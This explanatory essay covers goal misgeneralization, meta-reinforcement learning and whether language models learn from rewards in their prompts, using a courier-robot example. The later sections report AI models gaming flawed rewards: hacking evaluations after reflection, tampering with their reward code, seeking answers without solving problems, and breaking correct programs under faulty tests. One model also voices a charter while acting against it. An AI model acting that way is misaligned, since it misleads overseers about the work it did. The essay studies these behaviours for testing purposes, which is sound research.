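OpenAI's study changes what a model gets rewarded for, while the maze study tests what remains of an earlier goal. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is a closer counterpart to the maze study. Its language models choose which of five ships to send on a trade route. Early in training, the models read documents about dispatchers who either follow a charter of seven rules or maximize profit. They then learn the task from 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit lead to the same choice, and are tested on cases where the two lead to different choices.

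With these ambiguous examples, the early stage determined the outcome, as in the mazes. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and one that had read about profit chose profit 92 percent of the time. But when 164 of the examples (2 percent) favored the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13 and 46 percent, even though the early stage had included 190 million tokens, or fragments of text, about the original motive.

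That looks much more fragile than the persistence Brown and Young found, but the two results may be consistent. The old goal was absent from the second-stage mazes without distractors, so the agent could not lose reward by going to it. The 164 examples, however, showed the model rejecting its old motive. Earlier values may survive as long as later training doesn't address them, and weaken quickly once it does. One could test this directly by placing the first-stage object in the second-stage mazes as an unrewarded distractor and measuring how much the agent still values it.

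The type of later training also matters. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used ambiguous worked examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Some models that reasoned in writing quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

Baines and colleagues also found weaker generalization than OpenAI did. Even when every worked example favored the charter, examples covering five of its rules did not reliably teach the other two. Reading about all seven rules raised compliance with those two from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The charter's rules are invented and somewhat arbitrary, so knowing five of them gives little reason to follow the rest. Honesty about medicine and honesty about code probably have more in common, and a language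 model has read plenty of text that connects them.

Evidence on the order of training is also mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose early training included positive writing about AI stayed more aligned than others after identical later training. But Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that what came last mattered more. They trained small language models on ordinary web text and on text about handling harmful requests, in both orders, and then applied the same further training for general helpfulness. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 2.6 points if the safety text had come last and by 12.7 if it had come first. The benefit of ending on safety text nearly disappeared when that text made up only about 0.01% of the preceding training.

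Results from both kinds of system support the claim that training history affects which goal carries over, but there is no common rule for which training stage has the most influence. No one has shown that the formula fitted to the mazes predicts anything about language models.

Unlike the mazes, the language-model studies show that a model's test scores and stated goals can be poor guides to how it will act after further training. Lu and colleagues compared models that scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and following instructions. After identical further training, one lost 32 points on refusal and the other 24. In the shipping task, the charter model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A company that buys a courier's language model should therefore ask what the model was trained on, and repeat the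 delivery tests after every further round of training, even if the model still gives the right answers about nameplates.

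## Testing agents trained to adapt within a few episodes

If a courier robot learned in training to head for red paint, the rewards in a new building might correct this, provided the robot keeps learning after the move. Meta-RL trains agents to make such corrections quickly, but the amount of evidence they need depends on the tasks they trained on, and for some goals no amount may be enough.

### How RL² trains a network to adapt

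*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains an agent that keeps a memory of its past actions and rewards from one episode to the next. Each trial consists of several episodes of one task, drawn from a distribution of tasks such as random mazes with a target in a random place. The memory resets between trials. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total discounted reward over the whole trial.

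Scoring the whole trial trains the network to learn during the trial. In the maze task, the agent earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 per time step, and the maze and target stay the same throughout the trial. The agent does best if it searches efficiently in the first episode, remembers where the target was and goes straight there in the next. It gets no direct reward for searching or remembering, but both raise its total. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as learning at two speeds. The weights change once every several episodes and only during training, while the internal state changes at every step, even after training.

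Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown payout chances. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected 6.7 rewards on average, as many as the best hand-designed method, while random picking collected 5.0. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9 and the best hand-designed method collected 463.7. The same kind of network did as well as that method when trained to imitate it, so the network was capable of the better strategy but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. When an agent adapts badly in a test, the cause may likewise simply be unfinished training.

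### Adapting means inferring the task

An agent at the start of a trial can't observe which task it is in. Two mazes may look identical from the entrance and have their targets at opposite ends. The best action then depends on how probable each task is, given what has happened so far. Beck and colleagues put this formally by treating the identity of the task as a hidden part of the environment's state. It follows that an optimal agent can discard most of its history. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) notes that such an agent needs only the current state and the probability of each task. By Bayes' rule,

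probability of a task given the history ∝ prior probability of the task × probability of the history under that task

The agent's prior comes from the training tasks. Training maximizes the average return over those tasks, so an agent that treated a rare task as common would lose reward on average. Designers therefore set the prior when they choose those tasks, usually without thinking of it as a prior.

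In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether meta-trained networks behave like Bayes-optimal agents. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough that the optimal strategy could be calculated. Over 20 steps, the networks' behavior was almost indistinguishable from that strategy. An optimal agent keeps a summary of what it has observed, which in the simplest bandits is just a count of each arm's successes and failures. The researchers trained a second network to translate between such summaries and the first network's internal states, and the translation worked well in both directions.

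These results are strong evidence about small tasks that come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In a more complex setting, such as a busy office building, a network may fall well short of ideal inference. The results also don't show what a network does when the new task never came up in training.

### How many deliveries it takes to change course

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose most of the courier company's clients want every parcel left at the red door, where a clerk sorts them, and a few want each parcel taken to the door on its label. The robot can tell which kind of client it is working for only from the counter. In meta-training, 99 of every 100 buildings belonged to red-door clients, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favor of red.

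The company now sends the robot to a client who wants parcels taken to the door on the label. In four deliveries out of five, the label names the red door, so the delivery gives no evidence about whether the label or the color matters. In the fifth, the label names another door. The counter also misreads one parcel in five. If the robot leaves a parcel at the red door when the label names another, a reading of zero has a probability of 0.8 if the label matters and 0.2 if the color does. Each such reading therefore favors the label by 4 to 1, and after n of them the odds in favor of red are 99/4ⁿ.

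| Distinguishing deliveries so far | Odds, red to label | Probability that the label matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 24.8 to 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 6.2 to 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 1.5 to 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.39 to 1 | 72% |

The robot needs four distinguishing deliveries before the label becomes the better bet. If one delivery in five is distinguishing, that takes about 20 deliveries on average. The chance of getting at least four in only five deliveries is under 1 percent, and a tester would have to allow 32 deliveries for a 90 percent chance. Addressing every test parcel to a door that isn't red would take far fewer deliveries. These figures assume that the counter reads the distinguishing parcels correctly, since each misreading cancels out one correct reading.

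A robot that takes its first three distinguishing parcels to the red door may therefore be making the best possible use of its evidence, so those deliveries don't show that it ignores reward. To find out whether the prior explains the delay, the company can train copies of the robot with different mixes of clients. At prior odds of 9 to 1, an ideal robot needs two distinguishing deliveries before it switches doors, and at 999 to 1 it needs five. If a copy trained at 9 to 1 still goes to the red door after fifteen, something other than the prior is contributing to the delay. The company can also replace the robot's reward input with a constant. If the robot then delivers exactly as before, its reward input wasn't affecting where it took the parcels.

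If no training building had a client who cared about labels, the prior probability of such a client is zero, and multiplying it by four any number of times still gives zero. The robot never recovers under this calculation, even with a perfect counter. A real network doesn't store exact probabilities, and it might happen to do something sensible after a string of zeros unlike anything in training, though its training hadn't taught it to.

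More training tasks of the same kind don't solve this. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves an upper bound on how far an agent's return can fall between its training tasks and a different set of test tasks. One term in the bound is

√(2D) / (1 − γ)

where D measures how much the two sets of tasks differ in their starting states, dynamics and rewards, and γ is the discount factor. This term doesn't depend on the number of training tasks. Because it is part of an upper bound, a large value allows a large drop in return but doesn't predict one, so only a test can show what an agent will do.

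### What AdA receives and what it has to discover

In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team showed that meta-RL could work far beyond bandits and small mazes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its agent, AdA, and the three-dimensional world where it trained, XLand 2.0, which has over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a layout, a goal and a set of production rules. Under one such rule, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube disappear when they come close together, and a new object takes their place. (The paper swaps the words "trial" and "episode". Here an episode is still a single run.)

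The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution and measured its reward in the last episode. With more episodes to practice, AdA improved on over 80 percent of the tasks. It kept improving up to 13 episodes, although it had trained with at most six. In one task, it tried different pairs of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, until it found the right pair. It then repeated the solution more efficiently.

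AdA improved about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks, though the players complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another. Such tool use is extremely rare in XLand, and either a low prior on tool use or a lack of practice with tools could explain the failure.

At every step, AdA receives an encoding of its goal along with the image, its previous action and its previous reward, so it doesn't have to discover the goal. It may have to discover the production rules, because the program can hide a whole rule, one of the rule's objects or the condition that triggers the rule. AdA's improvement over episodes therefore shows that it can work out how to reach a goal it has been given.

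To learn whether rewards can change what AdA pursues, a tester would have to blank out the goal encoding or replace it with a wrong one, while still rewarding the original goal. AdA might well do badly, because the encoding was always right in training. In the courier calculation, this would correspond to a prior of zero that the encoding is false.

### An agent that kept following a misleading partner

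Rewards failed to correct the sphere-visiting agent described by Shah and colleagues, which followed a misleading partner while observing negative reward. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) had built the agent to learn from others, and their paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, describes the method as memory-based meta-learning. The agent's design resembles RL², but it has to adapt within a single episode.

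Each episode has a random circular order in which the agent should visit the spheres, and the reverse order is equally good. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct sphere and -1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random order is right only one time in twelve, so watching an expert partner helps. During training the expert often left partway through, which forced the agent to remember the route, and it became very good at this. In 1,000 test episodes, every full circuit it completed correctly went in the direction the expert had shown.

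Shah and colleagues based their result with the misleading partner on 100 runs with five spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues show two episodes that make the failure appear even more persistent. In one, the partner demonstrated a correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed it into the wrong order, although it had just earned plenty of reward for the right one. In the other, the partner demonstrated a wrong order and left, but the agent kept repeating that order alone, so simply being drawn to the partner can't explain its behavior there.

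The researchers also found a neuron in the agent's network that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether the reward was positive or negative. This single neuron is only weak evidence that the network doesn't track reward, since other parts of the network may do so.

Bhoopchand and colleagues find the failure unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had never been in an episode where it would have done better to stop trusting its partner. Like the courier, the agent had a prior of zero, in this case on the possibility that its partner was wrong. They hypothesize that training with a mixture of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with other objectives, would teach the agent whom to follow, but they did not test this.

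The agent coped with some conditions it had never met in training. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's movements, the agent still learned and remembered the right order at noise levels up to 30 percent. But copying an expert with this much noise still earns reward, so the agent didn't have to change its strategy.

This may not be goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the agent be capable of the intended task. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the agent could not solve the task without a partner, so it may have lacked the skill of finding an order by experiment. In that case, it could only have done better by standing still. A tester could settle this by training the agent a little more with both honest and misleading partners. If it quickly learned to abandon the misleading ones and find the order itself, it was already capable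 of the task.

### Ten thousand environments and one reward

An agent that has trained in thousands of different environments can still fail to adapt to a new one. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show why in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. They vary environments and reward functions separately, because programs can now generate environments easily, while useful rewards remain hard to design.

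Their simplest test, ColorGrid, is a grid in which each cell gives a hidden reward. The agent sees a label for its cell, but the labels are in a hidden, scrambled order, so a step to the next cell looks like a jump across the grid. The agent has to work out both the layout and which cell gives the highest reward. On a 9-by-9 grid with six episodes per trial, an agent based on RL² did better on new tasks when it had trained on more layouts or more reward functions. It had to train on many of both to do about as well on new tasks as on training tasks. The agent learned from recordings of random behavior, which the researchers say puts it at a slight disadvantage.

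In Wind, the agent crosses a plane toward a hidden goal while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Training covered every wind direction, but no training goal lay in the upper left quadrant. The reward rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, so even in the excluded quadrant the agent can use the reward at each step to judge whether it is getting closer. A standard meta-RL agent handled new goals in the three familiar quadrants, but in the fourth it did significantly worse than the hybrid agent that Grigsby and colleagues propose.

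In the clearest case, researchers trained agents on 10,000 versions of a simulated two-legged walker, with different body shapes, joints, motors and ground friction, and rewarded only walking forward. On new bodies, agents trained with standard meta-RL did well at walking and at the closely related tasks of standing and running, but they failed to follow the reward when it was for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. Under the reward for walking backward, an upright walker earns nothing if it moves forward at one meter per second, half the maximum if it stands still, and the maximum if it moves backward at one meter per second. An agent walking forward at that speed could therefore have raised its reward just by slowing down.

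Training with 10,000 bodies gave the agent experience with many kinds of movement but only one objective, so reward could help it identify its body but not its task. A tester should therefore ask how many reward functions an agent trained on, not just how many environments. The low returns could come from a walker that strides forward regardless of its reward, which has misgeneralized its goal, or from one that tries to crouch and falls over, which lacks a skill. To tell them apart, the tester has to watch the walkers or record their speed and posture.

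### Inferring a reward that was never part of training

The hybrid agent, MetaBFM, combines meta-RL with a behavior foundation model, which learns many behaviors without any reward from the environment. One part of such a model turns each state s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features. Any list of weights z then defines a possible reward,

r = φ(s) · z

which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Training produces a single policy that takes z as an input and tries to act well for whichever reward that z defines. In a new task, the agent looks for the z that best fits the rewards it has observed, by minimizing the sum of (observed reward − φ(s) · z)² over the states it has visited. It then acts according to that z.

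Suppose the courier had just two features, one for being at a red door and one for being at the addressed door. If it delivers to an addressed red door and earns a reward of 1, that shows only that the weights on the two features sum to 1. If it then delivers to a red door with the wrong nameplate and earns 0, the weight on red must be 0 and the weight on the address must be 1. The courier still needs to meet a situation where only one of the features is present, but it doesn't need to have trained on one. Real models learn their features, and MetaBFM uses between 160 and 256.

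MetaBFM updates its estimate at every step. It acts on a z drawn at random from those that remain plausible, rather than always using the best-fitting one, so it tries alternatives while it is uncertain. It still infers the reward from a prior, but this prior covers every reward that can be expressed as a weighting of the features, instead of only the rewards used in training.

In ColorGrid, behavior foundation models adapted to new rewards in one fixed layout but failed when trained on several. MetaBFM therefore adds a network that uses the agent's recent movements to estimate which environment it is in. In a simulated humanoid robot, a similar addition recovered much of the accuracy lost by training under varying wind and gravity.

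The agent also has two settings that the tester can change without retraining, to make it follow rewards as an ordinary meta-RL agent would, explore new places, or infer the reward through z. When inferring the reward in Wind's excluded quadrant, it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training trials had only three. With the walkers, it kept improving at all three new behaviors long after the two episodes it had in training. In exchange for this flexibility, it was noticeably worse than ordinary meta-RL at plain walking.

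MetaWorld, a set of 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, provides a more direct comparison. After training on 45 of the tasks, the agent faced a new objective in all 50 environments, moving its gripper to a hidden target. The reward increased steadily as the gripper got closer. The agent's success stayed near chance both when it followed rewards in the ordinary way and when it explored. When it inferred the reward, it kept improving well beyond the two episodes in each training trial.

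All three results come from the same weights, so the network could evidently move the arm to the targets. This is close to the check that Shah and colleagues' definition requires, and it suggests that the ordinary mode's problem was using the new reward, not controlling the arm. On the training tasks, the agent in that mode largely repeated its first attempt in later episodes. However, the MetaWorld results come from a single training run, and the researchers chose only targets near places the agent had reached while exploring.

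The agent failed at the five tasks it had not trained on, in both the ordinary mode and the inference mode. Knowing what earns reward is of little use to an agent that has never learned the necessary movements.

The number of test episodes can also change which agent looks best. On the MetaWorld training tasks, a version of MetaBFM that varied its guesses about z only a little stopped improving early. A version that varied them more was still improving after 25 episodes, but a tester who stopped after two would have preferred the first version because it did better in the second episode. Grigsby and colleagues also leave open how to choose in practice between following rewards as in training and inferring them afresh. A company would need some test deliveries, or a rule that the robot can apply itself, to decide which mode suits a new building.

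In all of these experiments, the reward in the new environment was correct. An agent that can learn a new objective from a few rewards is easier to correct, but also easier to mislead with a faulty reward, such as a counter that registers only parcels left at reception. The same concern applies to language models that read their past rewards as text, even though most never had this kind of meta-training.

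## Testing what a language model learns from rewards in its input

Suppose a language model runs the courier and reads a list of its past deliveries, with the counter's reading after each one. If the model delivers better as the list grows, it may be learning from the rewards, or it may be learning only from the deliveries. In the second case, it would improve just as much with the readings hidden.

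### Training a network on records of learning

The term "in-context reinforcement learning" comes from work on networks that researchers trained for this purpose. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved the full record of each run, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each action in a record from everything before it. Training minimized

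−Σ log P(action at step t | all earlier observations, actions and rewards, and the current observation)

The agent in each record keeps improving, so to predict its next action, the network has to infer from the earlier rewards what a slightly better agent would do. In a new task, the network's weights stay fixed and it chooses the actions itself, so the record in its input fills with its own results.

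For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on records of agents that had already finished learning. In most tasks, this network didn't improve with experience. When they gave it a mediocre agent's record to start from, it kept performing about as well as that agent, while the network trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. That network also needed a long enough input, and in one environment near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

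One of their tests set a proxy against the reward in a bandit problem with ten arms and 100 pulls. In training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95 percent of the time, and in the test, the even-numbered arms were. The network did nearly as well in the test as the standard bandit algorithm whose records it had learned from. A network trained with RL², the memory-based method from the previous section, handled ordinary bandits but not the reversed ones. This test is easier than the courier's prior of zero, because even-numbered arms had been better in 5 percent of training cases. In the navigation tasks, the researchers also let the network continue for 160 or 1,000 episodes, far more than a courier would get in a new building.

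Much less experience can be enough if a transformer has been trained to use it. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to output the best action in a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward, given the record of an exploratory walk. In new grids, it earned nearly the maximum return if the walk had reached the reward just once. When the walk had taken a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent by chance. These results tell us little about a general language model that only gets a prompt.

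### Prompting a frozen model with its own scores

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that ordinary language models already have this ability. In their method, the model answers a question and a program scores the answer. The next prompt includes the answer and its score, which is labelled "Reward" and is the only feedback the model gets. The prompt also tells the model either to try something completely different or to use its earlier attempts to get a higher reward. In one version these two instructions alternate, and in another the model chooses between them.

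In one task, the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model also supplied the rewards by rating, after each step, how likely it was that the remaining numbers could still make 24. After 50 attempts per problem, it had solved 90 percent of the 100 problems. The table compares this method with independent attempts and with Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model writes feedback to itself. All the figures for the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, count the best attempt so far.

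| Task | Past scores in the prompt | Independent attempts | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (problems solved) | 90% | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| ScienceWorld (return out of 100) | 88 | 75 | 83 | 74 |
| Guessing the abstracts of new papers (word overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In a creative writing task, an automatic judge preferred the method's texts to Reflexion's 59 percent of the time and to the best of the independent attempts 94 percent of the time. On competition mathematics, the open model Qwen3-32B solved 33 percent of one set of problems with the method and 17 percent with Self-Refine. The advantage was less consistent when the same model could reason at length before answering. With long reasoning, it solved 80 percent of another set with the method and 83 percent with Self-Refine.

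These gains could come from seeing past attempts, whatever their scores. To check, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and performance dropped. It was also significantly worse when they left the rewards out and only asked for answers unlike the earlier ones. Neither check isolates the effect of the reward very well. When every reward is zero, the model sees all its attempts marked as failures, including the good ones, which is different from seeing no rewards. The second check also changed the instruction, because they always asked for something new.

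The test with abstracts is better evidence. GPT-4.1 mini was given only the titles of 30 papers and asked to write their abstracts. Its reward for each attempt was the share of the real abstract's wording that the attempt contained. It kept improving for 200 attempts, and did better than the best of 1,024 independent attempts. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the abstracts and probably used the scores to identify which guesses were right. But this measure doesn't penalize extra words, so some of the gain may have come from writing longer abstracts.

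Song and colleagues also attached rewards of 1 or 10 at random to past answers in Qwen3-32B's input and measured how much attention each part of the network gave to each answer. Attention correlated with the reward in 597 of the 2,048 attention heads they examined, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The rewards therefore affect the network's attention, but this result doesn't show how much they affect what it writes next.

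### Changing the rewards and keeping the attempts

A cleaner test keeps the past attempts and changes only the numbers attached to them. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, did this with ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each science task, with up to ten past programs or all past science attempts in its prompt. The prompt showed true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards:

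flipped reward = highest possible reward + lowest possible reward − true reward

A program that passed 90 percent of its tests would thus appear with a reward of 0.1.

The model did clearly better with true rewards than with independent attempts. But it did about as well with random rewards or none, and flipping the rewards made it only slightly worse on the programming problems. If the rewards had caused the improvement, flipping them should have eliminated it.

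The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. On one set of programming problems, the model did 3.7 percentage points better with true rewards than with no rewards, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0. Each set had only 40 tasks, and the tasks varied a lot.

Another complication is that the attempts themselves drift apart over 50 rounds, because the model reacts to different rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore collected five attempts per problem in advance and used the same five in every condition. They ran this control with six models on 30 problems from each programming set, or 360 model-problem pairs in all:

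| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Showing past attempts with true rewards didn't help | 213 (59.2%) |
| It helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 (36.9%) |
| It helped, and true rewards beat both random and flipped ones | 14 (3.9%) |

Only the 14 pairs in the last row count as reward-sensitive, and no model had more than two of them in either set. This low count is hard to interpret as evidence against learning from reward. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still give the best of the three scores in a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. A count as low as 14 suggests that many scores tied, and a tie counts as insensitive. The result therefore shows that a clear benefit from true rewards is rare, but it does not measure the average effect. Rewards looked more important when the model built up its own list of attempts. In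 one of the programming sets, half of the improvement then counted as reward-sensitive.

### Copying past attempts

To measure the effect of reward more directly, Kwon and colleagues counted how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced programs from its prompt. They sampled 500 answers per condition and treated two programs as the same if they had the same structure. Its answers matched one of the ten stored programs 16.3 percent of the time when the prompt contained no past attempts, and 34.3 percent of the time when it contained the programs without rewards.

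The model also copied bad programs. It wrote the lowest-scoring program in 0.7 percent of answers when it hadn't seen that program, and in 3.1 percent when it had. Attaching the program's true low reward reduced this to 2.5 percent, which undid only a quarter of the increase.

The researchers also measured how much more probable a program became when it was in the prompt. For the lowest-scoring program, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.416 with no reward attached. Adding a reward changed this increase by at most 0.058, or about 14 percent. The largest change came from falsely labeling the program as the best, which brought the increase to 0.474. With the true label, the increase was 0.360. Switching from the true label to the false one therefore changed the increase by 0.114, about 27 percent of the effect of showing the program without a reward. This is still small, but about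 twice the change measured against no reward.

Two other changes to the prompt did little to reduce copying. Setting every reward to zero lowered the share of copied programs only from 30.5 to about 27 percent, and an explicit instruction to try something different left it at about 30 percent. Position had a much larger effect. Moving the highest-scoring program to the end of the list raised how often the model copied it from 3.0 to 13.2 percent.

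Broken programs helped the model about as much as intact ones. When the researchers shuffled the lines in the middle of each stored program, the model's average reward on one set was 0.243, compared with 0.245 for intact programs. Inserting a random token that broke the program gave 0.242. The average fell to 0.122 when the stored programs were attempts at a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that past attempts help because they look like attempts at the right task, and that the details matter little. The ScienceWorld results support this less clearly, because attempts at a different task did about as well there as the model's own history.

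This conclusion may not hold for the largest models. The six models tested were three open ones with 4 to 9 billion weights and three mid-range commercial ones, such as GPT-5 mini, and the copying experiments used only Qwen-3.5-9B. Song and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4.1 and with tasks that gave a reward for each step or allowed many more attempts. Flipping the rewards in Song and colleagues' experiments would be the obvious way to settle the disagreement, but no one has done it.

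### Ten examples that never showed the easy case

A prompt without rewards can also teach a model the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example conversations about arithmetic. In each one, a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asks for each variable in turn before giving the answer. They also instructed Gopher to give the value once all the variables were known.

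Gopher produced the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it produced needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it produced a question about the value of 6 before giving the answer 8. This behavior fits the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering, which the ten examples supported as well as they supported the intended goal. The model could clearly do the sum, so the needless question came from goal misgeneralization rather than poor arithmetic.

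Gopher is an old model, and a current one would probably answer 8 straight away. But the problem has the same structure as the red-door buildings, with ten examples and no distinguishing situation among them. A list of a courier's past deliveries can also lack a distinguishing situation, so the tester should check for one before concluding that the model ignores its rewards.

### Reflecting on a low score

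Rewards had a much larger effect in an earlier experiment, where models wrote about their scores before trying again. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested four OpenAI models on tasks with flawed rewards. Honest attempts got low scores, and only reward hacking earned a high one. After each low score, the researchers prompted the model to reflect on how it could do better. The model then tried again, with its earlier attempts, scores and reflections in its input, until it succeeded or ran out of attempts.

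In the main task, GPT-4o mini never hacked the reward in about 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2 percent of runs with reflection. The other models' rates were just above zero in single attempts, and the highest rate with reflection was 97 percent. More capable models generally needed fewer rounds to hack the reward.

Some increase is inevitable when a model gets several tries. If it hacks the reward with probability p in a single attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in k independent attempts is

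1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The highest single-attempt rate the researchers list for this task is 1.1 percent, for o1-mini. Ten independent attempts at that rate would give about 10 percent, so repetition alone can't explain a rate like 97 percent. The models must have been responding to something in the earlier rounds. But the researchers didn't test models that saw their scores and tried again without reflecting, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from reflection.

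No model succeeded by reflection alone at the most extreme task, which required changing the code that computed its reward. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts at the easier tasks. When those attempts came from runs with reflection, the model later tampered with its reward a few times in two of three training runs, but it never did when they came from single attempts. These experiments were small, and the training data consisted entirely of successful hacks, unlike in ordinary training.

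### What newer models do with faulty feedback

Newer models often hack rewards without any rounds of reflection. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models such as GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Every model hacked the evaluation at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 was the most likely to do so, and the Claude models were the least likely. Reinforcement learning that trained models to reason before answering raised the rate of hacking by 32 to 170 percent in four pairs of open models. Models also hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of the six models tested. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

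Current coding models show a similar tendency. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every frontier model tested tried to get the answers to unseen programming problems without solving them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to shortcuts learned in training. If that's right, a tester can't assume that a model learned a hack from the rewards in its prompt, because it may have learned it in training.

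*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with wrong feedback, which is closer to a faulty counter. It swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. After writing a program, the model saw one test that the program had failed and could revise it. A correct program fails the two faulty tests, so the feedback pushes the model to break it. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse after revising than on their first try. Claude's results kept falling over eight rounds, although they improved steadily when the tests were accurate. GPT-5 tended to break its program after a faulty test and repair it after a correct one.

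Most models rarely hard-coded the wrong answer. More often, they decided that they had misread the problem and rewrote the program to solve a different one. Such a model is hard to classify, because it may still be trying to do what the user wants but be mistaken about what that is.

After training on accurate feedback, the small model Qwen3 8B produced 855 revisions that a GPT-5 judge classed as reward hacking, up from 229. When the researchers added examples with faulty tests to the training, the number fell to 85. After eight rounds of revision, this version solved 50.5 percent of the problems, while the version trained only on accurate feedback solved 41.4 percent. But it did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with accurate tests, perhaps because it was slower to accept valid criticism.

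### Why the number matters less than the reflection

Flipping every reward barely affects one model, yet a few low scores can lead another to abandon an honest answer. This is probably partly because the rewards differ in how much they add to what the model already knows. A programming problem comes with a description of what the program should do. A score of 0.4 shows that something is wrong but not what, and the model would have tried to write a correct program anyway. In the tasks of McKee-Reid and colleagues, the model could learn from the low score that an honest answer would not earn the reward, which was not in the instructions. The failed tests in Chen and colleagues' experiment were even more informative, since they gave the model a specific input and the output its program supposedly should have produced.

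The models also differed in how much they could reason about their scores before answering. Kwon and colleagues' prompts asked for code alone, or for a single action with no explanation. A model that answers immediately has to produce a new program directly from ten programs and their scores, and the programs take up far more of the prompt than the scores. If the model first writes that the attempts using a certain method all scored badly, that sentence becomes part of its input and works much like an instruction.

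Some of Kwon and colleagues' additional results support this. When the model wrote a short thought before its answer, it copied the highest-scoring program more often (5.7 percent of answers instead of 3.0) and the lowest-scoring one less often (1.3 percent instead of 2.5). When the prompt contained a written summary of what had gone wrong instead of the programs themselves, the share of answers matching a stored program fell to about 12 percent, below the 16.3 percent for a model that had seen nothing. In ScienceWorld, the model did noticeably worse with flipped rewards than with true ones once the numbers were replaced with words from "failure" to "success".

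Other results count against this explanation. GPT-5 mini could reason before answering, yet it was reward-sensitive on only one problem in 30 in each programming set. In ScienceWorld, written reflections worked about as well as raw attempts with true rewards, and in Song and colleagues' experiments they usually worked worse. Reflection therefore doesn't reliably make a model better at its task, but it can help the model find strategies it would almost never try otherwise, including reward hacks when the reward is flawed.

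Training can strengthen the link between feedback and behavior. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model makes an attempt, receives feedback, writes a reflection and tries again, and training reinforces the successful second attempts. This improved results over standard reinforcement learning by up to 81 percent in complex multi-step environments. As such training spreads, findings about models that only read their past rewards may soon be out of date.

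### A protocol for the courier

No study has varied both the rewards and the reflection on the same tasks with the same model. A company could do so with a modest experiment. It would first collect ten past deliveries from buildings where the addressed door isn't red, five of them to the addressed door and five to a red one, and use the same ten throughout. The model's instructions say to deliver each parcel to the door on its label. The company then changes one thing at a time:

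| What the prompt contains | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| No past deliveries | How the model behaves without experience |
| Past deliveries with true rewards | Whether experience helps at all |
| The same deliveries with flipped rewards | Whether the model follows the reward against its instructions |
| The same deliveries without rewards | Whether the numbers add anything to the deliveries |
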